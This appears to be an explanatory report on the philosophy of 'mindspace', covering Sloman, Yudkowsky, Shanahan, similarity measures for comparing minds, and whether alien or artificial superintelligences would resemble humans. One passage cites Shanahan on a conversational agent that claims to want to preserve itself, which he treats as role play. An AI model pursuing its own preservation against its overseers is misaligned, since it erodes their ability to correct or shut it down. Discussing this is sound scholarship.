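# The Space of Possible Minds and Whether Alien Intelligences Could Lie Near Ours

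## The idea of a space of possible minds

Mindspace, or the space of possible minds, is the set of all minds that could exist, pictured as a space in which more similar minds lie closer together. The mind of each human, crow and octopus is a point in it, and so would be the mind of any alien or thinking machine. Philosophers and AI researchers use the picture mainly to reason about minds nobody has met and how much they would share with familiar ones.

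The phrase "space of possible minds" goes back to *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, a 1984 paper by the British philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman. Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist who has drawn a two-axis map of the space, explained on the website Edge that it includes the animals of Earth, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and AI built in any way. Most of the space is therefore unoccupied. A mind belongs to it just by being possible, but a further process such as evolution, engineering, training or copying has to bring that mind into existence.

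### Many kinds of mind instead of one dividing line

Sloman wanted to drop the usual question of which animals or machines have minds. According to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman's 1984 paper starts instead from "behaving systems", a term that covers people, animals and machines without deciding in advance which of them think. The tasks Sloman then set were to survey what the different systems can do and to work out how different virtual machines would explain those abilities. A virtual machine here consists of information processes rather than hardware, as an operating system does, and two computers with different chips can run the same one.

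Asking whether someone is conscious, yes or no, can lead to contradictory answers. Sloman, in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, imagines a sleepwalker who gets dressed, opens a door and walks downstairs. She must have seen the clothes, the door handle and the stairs, and most people would say that anyone who sees things is conscious. But most people would also say that anyone asleep is unconscious. Watching her more closely will not settle the question, because the problem is with the word "conscious". Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, proposes that everyday mental concepts carry unspoken assumptions about a mind's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. That would explain why the words work well enough for waking adults but fail for systems that are organised differently.

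Sloman's remedy is to ask about many particular capabilities instead of one big property. His example is an imaginary mathematician without a body, which looks for proofs, becomes anxious when a proof starts to look flawed, and never has toothache. Sloman would rather say that this design supports emotions of types E22 and E33, and argue about the details of those types, than debate with critics whether it has real emotions. The catalogue of types does not exist yet, and Sloman admits that researchers lack good concepts even for comparing complex designs.

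Sloman expected the space of possible minds to have many discontinuities, rather than one dividing line or a smooth slope from the simplest creatures up to people. *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (Sloman, 1996) gives examples. Getting faster is a continuous change, but acquiring a notation for nesting structures inside one another to any depth is a jump, and so is going from reacting to deliberating. A purely reactive agent responds as soon as something triggers it, and Sloman suspects that insects work this way. A deliberative agent can represent several possible actions, compare them and choose one before doing any of them. His later work describes intermediate designs, such as animals in which the impulses to fight and to flee compete until one wins, so the change from reacting to deliberating may consist of several smaller jumps.

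Yampolskiy lists fifteen ways the 1984 paper divides possible minds. Some concern machinery, such as whether a mind works serially or in parallel. Others concern motives, such as whether it can postpone a goal or has motives about its own motives. Still others concern how it deals with the outside world, such as whether it can model other minds. If all fifteen were either-or choices, they would allow 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, combinations, though some choices surely rule out others.

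### Designs and niches

By the 1990s Sloman had come to distinguish two spaces. *Design space* contains the possible architectures. *Niche space* contains sets of requirements that an architecture might have to meet, such as finding food, avoiding predators and winning mates for an animal, or whatever the engineer needs for a robot. The task is then to study how the two spaces relate.

Designs and niches do not match up one to one. Many designs can succeed in the same niche, as the variety of life on Earth suggests, and a design that excels in one niche may fail in another. Sloman's example is the Turing test, which a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell it from a person in a text conversation. The test covers a tiny part of niche space, and a machine could pass it easily yet be unable to learn to fly an airliner safely. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*,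 Sloman (2008) prefers to compare designs through structured descriptions of their strengths and weaknesses under various conditions, as a useful consumer report does, rather than through scores.

Pairing designs with niches helps when the minds are alien. If biologists learned that the inhabitants of another planet hunt in groups, raise their young and make tools, they would know something about the inhabitants' niche, which would narrow the range of possible designs but not determine a single one. Niches also change because, as Sloman points out, organisms form part of one another's surroundings, so a change in the design of one species alters the requirements on its neighbours.

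He also asks which designs can turn into which others. Frog spawn becomes a frog within one lifetime. He suspects that no treatment would make a frog's egg grow into a giraffe, and he does not know whether any sequence of evolutionary pressures could lead from frogs to giraffes, perhaps through a simpler ancestral form. A point in mindspace can therefore be possible but unreachable from a given starting point.

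### How small the human region is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, drew a much simpler map in 2008, which he describes in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. A tiny dot inside a sphere holds all humans, who cannot differ much from one another because they belong to a single sexually reproducing species. An ellipse around the dot holds *transhuman* minds, which may be far cleverer than any human but would still be people as humans understand people. The region around the ellipse holds *posthuman* minds, meaning everything that a transhuman might grow up into. The rest of the sphere is *minds-in-general*, including AIs too odd to count even as posthuman.

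The whole sphere lies within a wider space of *optimisation processes*, which are, roughly, processes that steer towards some outcomes and away from others. Natural selection is one such process. It produces eyes and wings, but it lies outside the sphere because it is not a mind. Yudkowsky thinks that AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, arguably belongs outside the sphere too. He doubts that people would recognise it as a mind.

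Yudkowsky drew the map to discourage the question "What will Artificial Intelligences be like?" Humans form a natural class because they share a brain architecture. He argues that AIs form no such class, and that the term "AI" is about as informative as a word for everything that isn't a duck. Two AI designs might have less in common than a human has with a petunia, since human and petunia cells at least share ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that has barely changed in two billion years. The petunia illustrates shared chemistry better than shared minds, because petunias have no minds. Yudkowsky's case rests on the contrast in architecture and on a counting argument about minds that a trillion bits could specify. He concludes from the counting argument that one should be slow to claim that all minds do something or that none do.

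Where aliens belong on this map is unclear. Yudkowsky defines the transhuman region by resemblance (transhumans would still be people) and the posthuman region by descent (a transhuman might grow into a posthuman). An alien whom humans would readily accept as a person meets the first criterion but has no human ancestors. A second version, which Yudkowsky also published in 2008 and Yampolskiy quotes, puts the human circle inside a slightly larger circle for all biological life and leaves the rest of the map to other minds. If "all biological life" includes life on other planets, this version already places aliens close to humans. That placement may be right, but neither map is based on measurement, and the sizes of the circles reflect Yudkowsky's judgement.

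The wiki of the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, instead treats aliens and AIs alike. One can be fairly sure that a random human feels anger and sadness, sees and hears, and speaks a language. According to the wiki, these traits came from pressures in the environment of human ancestors, so nobody should expect them in a random alien or AI. On this view, an alien could lie as far outside the human dot as an AI.

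### Minds as programs

Yampolskiy tries to make "all possible minds" precise by representing minds as numbers. He starts from materialism, the view that minds are wholly physical. If materialism is right, he reasons, accurate software simulations of human and animal minds are possible, and those simulations are computer programs. He therefore treats the space of minds as the space of programs that show intelligence when given a suitable body, physical or virtual. Every program is a string of ones and zeros, which represents a whole number, so every mind corresponds to a whole number.

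From this he concludes that there are infinitely many minds. Suppose a mind M has the favourite number N, and a copy of M is changed only so that its favourite number is N + 1. If a single differing fact is enough to make a different mind, the copy is a new mind, and one can repeat the step forever. A variant of the proof keeps the facts the same and adds a pause after each step of computation, lasting one nanosecond for the first mind, two for the second, and so on.

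The minds are also *countable*, because they form a subset of the whole numbers. This means that one could in principle list them so that each eventually appears. (The points on a line, by contrast, are uncountable, and every list of them leaves some out.) To produce the list, one would go through the whole numbers in order and keep those that encode minds. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, is an obstacle to this, because it shows that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether its behaviour has some given non-trivial property. Yampolskiy suggests a time limit on the test. The test would then always finish, but it would presumably miss minds that take longer than the limit to detect.

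Yampolskiy's argument requires more than materialism, because a materialist can hold that a simulated brain no more thinks than a simulated storm makes anyone wet. It also requires computationalism, the view that running the right program is enough to have the mind, and the assumption that a finite program can capture a mind exactly. If some minds depend on continuously varying quantities to unlimited precision, no finite string can fully describe them. Sloman's divisions left room for both continuous and discrete systems. The argument also depends on how Yampolskiy defines a mind. He takes it to be a working intelligence with knowledge of its environment, and he excludes anything that cannot interact with its environment and with other minds.

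Even if one grants all of that, the proof that there are infinitely many minds does not show that they vary widely. It counts a woman who changes her favourite number as two minds, and infinitely many such minds could all belong to one *mental type*, meaning that they share an architecture, a set of motives and a way of representing the world. Yampolskiy calls the differences among humans trivial compared with the infinite range of possible minds, and notes that only about 100 billion people have ever lived. But any finite collection is a negligible fraction of an infinite list, however varied its members are. The numbering also does not measure how similar minds are. Two neighbouring numbers may encode programs with nothing in common, and the same mind could have several numbers because a programmer could write it in several ways. Given its assumptions, the account determines which minds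 are in the space but not how the space is arranged.

### Superintelligence and three questions about it

This report uses *intelligence* to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word roughly this way in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and distinguishes intelligence from the goals it serves. *General intelligence* is this skill across a wide range of problems, which humans have and a chess program lacks. A *superintelligence* is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. A calculator does not qualify, and neither does a mind that is as capable as a human but in different areas.

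Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea that machines might get that far to I. J. Good. He proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be clever enough to make themselves cleverer, would then find further improvements, and would soon far surpass human intelligence. Nothing in his proposal is specific to Earth, so if he was right, another civilisation with computers could set off the same process.

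Suppose one does. Three questions then arise about the superintelligence it builds:

- Would it be near its makers?
- Would it be near humans?
- Would it be near the superintelligences that humans build?

These are easy to confuse but should be kept separate, as a small example shows. Suppose we compare minds only by their motives, and the aliens evolved as social animals that fear injury, protect their offspring and resent free-riders. Bostrom thinks that motives like these would not be very surprising in an evolved alien, whereas an artificial mind need not have any of them. Suppose also that the aliens build a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi, and humans build one whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Both goals are Bostrom's examples. The aliens are then fairly near to humans. Their machine is far from both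 the aliens and humans but near the human-built machine, since each machine has one simple goal and no others.

If the aliens instead made their superintelligence by copying and enhancing one of their own brains, leaving its motives intact, it would be near its makers and fairly near humans in the space of possible minds. It would have almost nothing in common with the machine that counts sand.

The answers are not wholly independent, though. If distance in mindspace behaves like ordinary distance, then going by way of a third point can never be shorter than going direct. Write S for the alien superintelligence, M for its makers, H for humans and d for distance:

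d(S, H) ≤ d(S, M) + d(M, H)

If a superintelligence is near its makers, and its makers are near humans, it has to be fairly near humans too. If the makers are far from humans, the triangle inequality barely limits how far the superintelligence can be from humans. It could closely resemble its makers and be utterly strange to people, or it could have moved away from its makers and ended up closer to humans than they ever were.

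## What it means for two minds to be near each other

The distance between two minds is undefined until someone chooses what to compare. Two people can agree on every fact about octopuses and still disagree about whether an octopus is "close" to a human, because one is thinking of nervous systems and the other of curiosity. *Distance* therefore means how different two minds are under a stated choice of features and weights, which set how much each feature counts towards the total.

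### Five things to compare

Comparisons of minds usually concern one or more of these:

- *Architecture* is how the parts of a mind fit together, whatever the material.
- *Abilities* are what a mind can do. Sloman counted private performances among them, and Ball (2022), in *The Book of Minds*, quotes his examples: recognising a face, solving a problem and appreciating a poem.
- *Representations* are the internal patterns that stand for things in the world.
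- *Motives* are what a mind wants or aims at.
- *Experience* is what it is like to be that mind, if it is like anything.

Two minds can match in one respect and differ in another. A burglar and a householder may know the layout of a house equally well but want opposite things. A toddler and her father may both want the biscuits on the top shelf, though only he can work out how to get them.

Two minds can have similar conversational abilities but different architectures. A language model and a human cook, for example, can both explain how to boil an egg. But Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a separate computation for each. An operator could suspend the program between two tokens for any length of time without changing the answer. Nobody can pause a cook's brain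 this way, and if somebody could, the pan on the stove would keep heating during the pause.

A mind's motives are hard to infer from what it says. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) considers a simple conversational agent that says it wants to preserve itself. A person who said this would usually mean it, but Shanahan regards the agent's statement as role play, because the agent has no body, personal history or autobiographical memory, and so no self worth preserving.

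Experience is even harder to compare. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) doubts that human-level intelligence requires consciousness, and suggests that aspects of consciousness which occur together in humans could occur separately in a machine. The machine might be aware of its surroundings but feel no emotion and be incapable of suffering. Even among humans, experience might vary without anyone noticing. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen describes a thought experiment, dating back to John Locke, in which tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to another, and vice versa. Both people call tomatoes red, and no ordinary test of their abilities would tell them apart.

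The five may not vary independently. Kevin Kelly's *A Taxonomy of Minds*, a list published on The Technium, comes close to treating them as if they do. It includes general intelligence without self-awareness, self-awareness without general intelligence, and a human mind that merely runs very fast. But listing a combination does not show that it is possible, and Kelly himself assumes that minds face trade-offs, doing worse in some respects when they do better in others. If he is right, no mind is the best possible at everything. That would not rule out superintelligence, since a mind could beat every human at every task and still lose to a specialist machine at each of them.

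One could compare only behaviour instead of using the five headings. Yampolskiy proposes that two minds understand each other if they produce similar outputs when given the same inputs. This is easy to test, but it confuses understanding with resemblance. A detective can understand a murderer well enough to predict his next move without being disposed to make that move herself. Under this test, an alien would also count as remote from humans merely because it did not respond to English, even if its motives were much like human motives.

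### Shanahan's map

In 2016 Shanahan drew a map of the space of possible minds with two axes: how human-like a thing's behaviour is, and its capacity for consciousness. A brick is in the corner where both are lowest. His 2025 version adds chatbots built on language models. They use language in a very human-like way, but he considers them more exotic overall than a bee, an octopus or a cat, because humans and those animals all have bodies that move around in the world and share a biological ancestry.

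That placement combines a chatbot's fluency and its lack of a body into a single score for human-likeness, which hides how Shanahan weighed one against the other. A reader who cared mostly about conversation would put the chatbot much closer to people than to bees.

The map also leaves out features that separate minds. Shanahan imagines an entity whose behaviour is as complex as that of a whole human society but completely unintelligible to humans. He puts it next to the brick because, he argues, the language of consciousness can't usefully be applied to something nobody can understand. He adds that if the diagram had a third axis for complexity, the entity might be far from the brick. Any map with fewer axes than the space it depicts can make distant things look close, just as two aeroplanes at different heights can share a spot on a radar screen.

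Human-likeness is also only a comparison with humans. Two minds that are equally unlike humans may still be unlike each other, so the diagram cannot show whether an alien superintelligence would be near the superintelligences that humans build. Shanahan himself calls the diagram philosophically problematic and says that its purpose is "purely rhetorical".

### Comparing tables of dissimilarities

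Representations are the only item on the list for which researchers have developed fairly exact measures. The difficulty is matching the parts of one brain to those of another. Nobody can say which neuron in a crow corresponds to a given neuron in a human, and an alien might have no neurons.

*Representational similarity analysis* avoids this problem by comparing relations inside one mind with relations inside the other. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* illustrates the idea with the layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo. The cities differ too much in size for it to be useful to lay one street plan over the other, but one can measure how far the city hall is from the airport, the stadium and the university in each city, and check whether places that are relatively far apart in one are also relatively far apart in the other.

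For minds, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe three steps:

1. Present a set of items, such as pictures, and record the pattern of activity that each item produces in a brain region or a computer model.
2. For every pair of items, calculate how different the two patterns are, and enter the results in a table. A common measure of difference is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two patterns. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
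3. Do the same for the second brain or model, and correlate the two tables. A result near 1 means that the pairs which are far apart in one table are also far apart in the other.

In the third step, researchers often correlate the rank order of the pairs instead of the raw numbers, because the two tables may use very different scales. They can also build a table from behaviour by asking people how different two things seem. This method could be useful with aliens if they were willing to answer questions but not to have their brains scanned.

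A single person has more than one such table. Kriegeskorte and Kievit discuss a comparison between people's judgements of how dissimilar pictures were and the activity those pictures produced in the human inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Both separated living things from lifeless ones and faces from bodies. The judgements also strongly separated human from non-human things and natural from man-made ones. Anyone who claims that an alien represents the world as humans do would therefore have to say which human table they mean.

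### Matching strangers without shared labels

The third step assumes researchers know which row in one table goes with which row in the other. Suppose a human rates the difference between red and orange as 2, between red and blue as 7, and between orange and blue as 6. An alien has three internal states, a, b and c, and the differences are 6 between a and b, 2 between a and c, and 7 between b and c. If researchers guess that a is the alien's red, b its orange and c its blue, the two tables have a correlation of −0.5, and the alien seems to organise colours quite differently. But if c is red, a is orange and b is blue, the tables are identical and the correlation is 1.

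*Gromov-Wasserstein matching* makes no initial guess. It looks for the pairing under which the distances in one table best fit the distances in the other. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* gives the quantity to minimise:

GWD = min<sub>Γ</sub> Σ<sub>i,j,k,l</sub> (D<sub>ij</sub> − D′<sub>kl</sub>)² Γ<sub>ik</sub> Γ<sub>jl</sub>

D<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between items i and j in the first mind, and D′<sub>kl</sub> is the distance between items k and l in the second. Γ is the pairing, and Γ<sub>ik</sub> is large when item i goes with item k. The formula therefore looks at two items in one mind together with their proposed partners in the other, and adds a penalty if the first two are farther apart, or closer together, than their partners. In the colour example the first guess has squared mismatches of 16, 25 and 1, which add up to 42, and the correct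 pairing has a total of 0. (The formula also multiplies these totals by a constant, which does not affect the choice.)

With three items there are only six one-to-one pairings. With 93 items the number of pairings has 145 digits, so a computer cannot check them all. Instead, it starts from many different initial pairings, improves each one until no small change helps, and keeps the best one it finds, which may not be the best possible.

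Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, applied both measures to 93 colours. They had 426 people with typical colour vision rate the difference between pairs of colours from 0 to 7, and compared the average ratings with distances in LAB, a standard mathematical model of colour. The ratings and the LAB distances had a correlation of 0.71, but when the researchers hid the labels, the matching procedure paired only 4.3% of the colours correctly, not far above the 1.08% expected by chance. The language model GPT-4's correlation with the human ratings was only slightly higher, at 0.77, but its match rate was 91.4%.

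A high correlation can mean that two minds share broad groupings, with reds in one area and blues in another, but arrange the items within each group differently. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* reports this pattern in humans, whose visual judgements of materials and verbal descriptions of them agreed on broad categories but did not match sample by sample.

The label-free method can also detect differences between people. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, repeatedly drew two separate groups of 128 people with typical colour vision and matched one group's table against the other's. On average, the procedure matched 51% of the colours correctly, and for 94% the correct match was among the top five candidates. It could not align colour-blind participants' table with that of people with typical vision. These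 results describe groups, not individuals, because no participant judged more than 162 of the 4,371 possible colour pairs.

It is less certain what a good match shows about experience. Kawakita and colleagues treat a match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. Allen points out that language models' colour structures can match those of people, but this does not show that the models consciously see any colour. Symmetry also limits the method. If three states are all equally far apart, every pairing of them with three others fits equally well, and the method cannot tell a mind from its mirror image. It works for colours only to the extent that human colour space is asymmetrical.

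Gromov-Wasserstein matching is still naturally suited to comparing minds that are strangers to each other, because it doesn't require knowing in advance which alien state goes with which human one. But it always returns a best pairing, even for two tables of random numbers, so somebody has to check whether the pairing means anything. Kawakita and colleagues could do this because they knew which colour each participant had seen. Humans and aliens could run a similar check by looking at the same stars or handling the same minerals, and revealing the labels at the end. It is much less clear how they would check a proposed match between human grief and some alien state, because grief can't be shown to both sides the way a mineral can.

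Neither measure, as researchers use it on pictures and colours, shows what a mind wants. A shepherd and a wolf might have the same table of differences among sheep, even though the shepherd wants to protect the sheep and the wolf wants to eat them.

### How short steps add up

By the triangle inequality, an alien superintelligence can be no farther from humans than the sum of its distance from its makers and their distance from humans. But that sum may be large enough that the superintelligence is not near humans, even if it is near its makers and they are near humans. Suppose that "near" means a distance of no more than 0.5. If the superintelligence is 0.4 from its makers and the makers are 0.4 from humans, both pairs are near, but the superintelligence may be 0.8 from humans. A longer chain of near pairs allows an even greater distance between its ends.

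The same inequality implies that a superintelligence very similar to its alien makers must be far from humans if the makers are. If the makers are 0.9 from humans and their superintelligence is 0.2 from the makers, the superintelligence must be at least 0.7 from humans. Otherwise, the path from the makers to humans through the superintelligence would be shorter than the direct distance.

Nearness can be traced through a chain of minds only if every comparison uses the same features and weights. If a superintelligence is near its makers in architecture, and the makers are near humans in motives, it doesn't follow that the superintelligence is near humans in either respect. It might share its makers' architecture but have a motive they lack, such as a desire to count grains of sand.

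It also requires a measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and some popular ones do not. Two tables can each have a correlation of 0.7 with a third table and no correlation with each other. If distance is 1 − r, the two steps of 0.3 add up to 0.6, but the direct distance is 1.0. So if an alien machine's table had a correlation of 0.7 with its makers' table, and the makers' table had a correlation of 0.7 with the human one, researchers could infer almost nothing about how the machine's table compared with the human one. The square root of the Gromov-Wasserstein quantity does obey the inequality, which is a reason to prefer it when comparing two minds through a third.

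### Whether similarity means anything without a purpose

The philosopher Nelson Goodman doubted that calling things similar is very informative by itself. In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), he considers luggage at an airport. A bystander may compare the bags by shape and colour, a passenger by owner and destination, and the pilot by weight. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. Any two things have some properties in common, so calling two minds similar tells us very little unless we specify in what respect.

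In 1969, the physicist Satosi Watanabe formalized a closely related worry as a theorem. Given n objects, suppose every possible set of them counts as a property, which an object has if it belongs to the set. There are then 2<sup>n</sup> properties, and any two different objects share exactly 2<sup>n−2</sup> of them, because a set that contains both can include or leave out each of the other n − 2 objects.

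The *ugly duckling theorem* makes a duckling as similar to a swan as one swan is to another, if similarity is measured by the number of sets that contain both. One duckling and two swans can form eight sets, including the empty set. The duckling and the first swan are both in two of them: the set of just those two birds and the set of all three. The two swans are also both in two. The counts are the same for two humans and a thermostat.

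The theorem does not depend on assuming odd properties such as "being either the duckling or the first swan", which one might object are not real properties. A finite list of ordinary properties is enough if it can tell all the objects apart, because combining those properties in every way with "and", "or" and "not" picks out every possible set of the objects. Two swans are more alike than a swan and a duckling only if some properties count for more than others, and the bare list gives no reason to weight them that way.

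People who ask whether two minds are similar usually have some use for the answer, and that use can determine how much each feature matters. A diplomat who wants to know whether an alien will keep a treaty should put great emphasis on its motives, while a surgeon who wants to repair an alien's brain should put it on the brain's architecture. Goodman's pilot is likewise right to compare luggage by weight when the question is whether the aeroplane can take off.

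Consider two hypothetical minds. One is an alien superintelligence that has never heard of Earth and is an enhanced copy of one of its makers, who evolved as social animals. The other is a human-built AI that knows nearly everything humans have written but has an unfamiliar architecture and unfamiliar motives. The following numbers are invented distances from humans, where 0 means no difference.

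| | Motives | Architecture | Knowledge | Total with equal weights | Total with knowledge tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien superintelligence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Human-built AI | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

With equal weights, the alien superintelligence is nearer to humans than the human-built AI is. If knowledge counts three times as much as each of the other features, the human-built AI is nearer. The order changes when the weight on knowledge passes 1.5, where both totals are 1.85, even though neither mind has changed.

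Which mind is nearer also depends on the rule for combining the features. If we take the largest single difference instead of the sum, both minds are equally far from humans, at 0.9. The units are a choice too, because nobody has shown that a difference of 0.2 in motives is the same size as a difference of 0.2 in knowledge. Stretching one scale has the same effect as giving that feature more weight.

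Appealing to a purpose therefore answers Goodman only in part. It shows that questions about nearness can have sensible answers, but a purpose seldom determines exact weights. How much architecture matters for predicting whether a mind will keep its promises is a factual question, and nobody has studied enough kinds of mind to answer it. It would be more honest to give a range and say that the alien superintelligence is nearer for every purpose on which knowledge counts for less than 1.5 times as much as each of the other two.

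If one mind is closer to humans than another on every feature, it is closer overall under any set of positive weights. A woman's identical twin is closer to her than an octopus is in architecture, abilities, representations and motives, and most people would add experience. Anyone disputing the overall ranking would have to find another feature on which the octopus is closer. There is no guarantee that an alien superintelligence and a human-built one would rank in the same order on every feature.

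### The greatest possible distance

There may be a limit to how much something can differ from a human mind and still be called a mind. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued for such a limit in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974).

To work out what a stranger's sentences mean in an unknown language, you need some idea of what she believes, but to work out what she believes, you need to know what her sentences mean. Davidson gets around this problem by assuming that most of her beliefs are true by your standards. If she makes the same sound whenever rain starts to fall, you suppose that she thinks it is raining. So if you succeed in interpreting her, you will always find that the two of you share many beliefs. Davidson also argues that any evidence that her sounds could not be translated would be equally good evidence that they were not speech. He holds that only creatures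 with a language have thoughts, so on his view humans would have no grounds for calling something a mind if they could never interpret it.

Davidson considers a way around his argument that resembles a chain of short steps through mindspace. Perhaps humans can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but the differences add up so that humans cannot translate Plutonian. The Saturnians could then vouch that Plutonian is a language. He replies by asking how humans would know that the Saturnians were translating. If a Saturnian said so, humans might begin to wonder whether they had understood the Saturnian.

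The reply is weaker if humans have other good evidence that they understand Saturnian, such as centuries of trade without a serious misunderstanding. If the Saturnians then used what the Plutonians told them to find a comet that no human telescope had seen, it would be stubborn to insist that no communication had taken place. Davidson's argument also concerns what humans have grounds to say, so it does not show that a mind beyond all human interpretation is impossible, unless being a mind is nothing more than being interpretable.

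It is hard to establish that something can never be interpreted, because failure to interpret it is evidence about the interpreters as well as about the thing. Shanahan imagines people finding a featureless white cube on the Moon, with no outward behaviour. After much study, scientists discover that the heat patterns inside it are a computation that simulates a world with an agent moving around in it. Engineers then find a way to put an object of their own into that world and interact with the agent. Anyone who had given up in the first year would have classed the cube as a mindless object.

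Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software designer, by contrast sets almost no limit on what counts as intelligence. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* (2022), he argues from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those of any other system. Brains and the swirling air in a planet's atmosphere are both such systems. He concludes that if the brain's activity counts as intelligence, so does the weather's, and that people looking for alien intelligence already have it all around them.

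He also imagines a space in which each point is a different set of computational rules, and minds that communicate easily lie close together. The human idea of excitement may apply to dogs, but it is not clear what it would mean for the weather, which lies much farther away. He thinks science shortens these distances. People once thought that an unknowable intelligence might be moving the planets, and they now have a mathematical account of that motion that they can follow.

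Wolfram admits there is no obvious way to attribute purposes or intentions to the weather. If intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and achieving goals, that admission defeats his case for calling the weather intelligent. A hurricane may perform a computation as intricate as a general's, but it has no goal that it would reach by another route if the first were blocked. His principle is also a conjecture, for which he claims growing evidence but not proof. Computations of equal sophistication can still differ in everything else on the list of five.

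If Davidson is right, any alien superintelligence that humans could recognise as a mind would have to share many human beliefs about ordinary things, such as where objects are and what happens when they collide. It would not have to share human aims. Humans could interpret a machine whose only aim was to calculate digits of pi, because they would see it gather energy, repair its circuits and carry on calculating.

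## Why minds might fall into clusters

Under a given measure of distance, minds could be spread evenly through mindspace or bunched together. Bostrom thinks human minds, at least, form a "small and fairly tight cluster". His examples are the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the slapstick comedian Benny Hill. He argues that their personalities seem vastly different only because people judge them against the differences found among humans. An observer who saw their brains side by side might not be able to tell whose was whose. Under a microscope, both would show the same layers in the cortex, the same types of neuron and the same chemical messengers.

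Bostrom's comparison concerns architecture, and he grants in a footnote that seemingly small differences can greatly affect how a brain works. The comparison also shows only that human minds are close to one another. A *cluster* is a region where a given process produces many minds, with few minds around it. The gap around human minds is partly an accident. Neanderthals presumably had minds much like those of modern humans, and if they and other extinct relatives had survived, the human cluster would have a less definite edge.

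### Three reasons for a cluster

Ordinary things fall into clusters for several reasons. No car has square wheels, because square wheels don't roll well. Living animals with feathers also have beaks, because they are all birds. Most keyboards for typing English have QWERTY in the top row because manufacturers kept copying earlier keyboards, although other layouts also work. Minds could cluster for any of these reasons, and which reason applies affects what we should expect of aliens.

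Some regions of the space of possible minds may hold no workable minds. Light takes about 40 milliseconds to travel the width of the Earth, so the parts of a mind that large could not all respond to one another within a millisecond. Bostrom argues that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal (the *orthogonality thesis*), but he allows for some "weak constraints". A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complicated motives. An intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might be possible, but it might not stay intelligent for long if it could modify itself.

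Limits like these would also apply to aliens, assuming they live under the same physics. But ruling out some minds doesn't necessarily leave the rest close together. Wheels have to be round, for example, but they can still vary widely in size. Sloman's discontinuities, such as the jump from reacting to deliberating, would also put gaps in mindspace, though we couldn't tell from those gaps how many minds lie on each side.

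Features may also come in bundles. In the late 1980s the American philosopher Richard Boyd proposed an account of natural kinds, which are groupings that exist in nature and not just in how people sort things. On his account, a kind is a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Robins have a red breast, a particular song and a particular way of nesting, and these stay together because robins breed with each other. No single property is essential, so a robin that cannot sing is still a robin. Philosophers call such a set a *homeostatic property cluster*.

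Human mental features come in bundles. A hungry man notices the smell of bread, becomes irritable and starts thinking about lunch, and these occur together because one body produces them all. A robot with a low battery could plan its next charge without getting irritable. So whether other minds share a bundle depends on why its features occur together. If planning requires memory in any mind, aliens that plan will also remember. But if hunger causes irritability only because of how mammals regulate their blood sugar, there is no reason to expect hunger to make aliens irritable.

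Boyd's account also makes sense of Yudkowsky's contrast between humans and AIs. The brain structure that humans share is a mechanism of the kind Boyd requires, and no comparable mechanism unites everything called "AI". A narrower group of AIs might have one, for instance if engineers trained them all by the same method on the same text.

A bundle of properties is not necessarily an important division of nature. Magnus (2014) argues in *NK≠HPC* that being a property cluster is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a natural kind, and that such clusters are better seen as what underlies some kinds. Sunscreen, sandals and paperbacks turn up together on beaches for causal reasons, but scientists have no use for a category that groups them. Similarly, finding that certain mental features occur together on Earth would not establish that they make up a basic type of mind.

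Minds can also cluster because of how they come into existence, even if nearby kinds of mind would also work. For example, a mind with human intelligence that never gets bored may be possible, but human reproduction hardly ever produces one. Like the QWERTY keyboard layout, this kind of cluster is a product of its history, so we would expect to find it on another planet only if a similar process operated there from a similar starting point.

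We can't tell from a region's emptiness alone whether minds can't work there or nothing has produced one there yet. If engineers build a mind there, the second explanation is right. If they try and fail, either could still be true, because the engineers may not be good enough yet.

### The trillion-bit argument

Yudkowsky's counting argument, from his essay on Read the Sequences, is a warning against generalising from the minds people know. It has five steps:

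1. Consider only the minds whose makeup someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer.
2. There are roughly 2<sup>1,000,000,000,000</sup> such specifications.
3. "All minds have property X" is false if even one mind lacks X, so each mind is a chance for the claim to fail.
4. "At least one mind has property X" is true if even one mind has X, so each mind is a chance for that claim to succeed.
5. So one should resist saying that all minds do something, or that none do.

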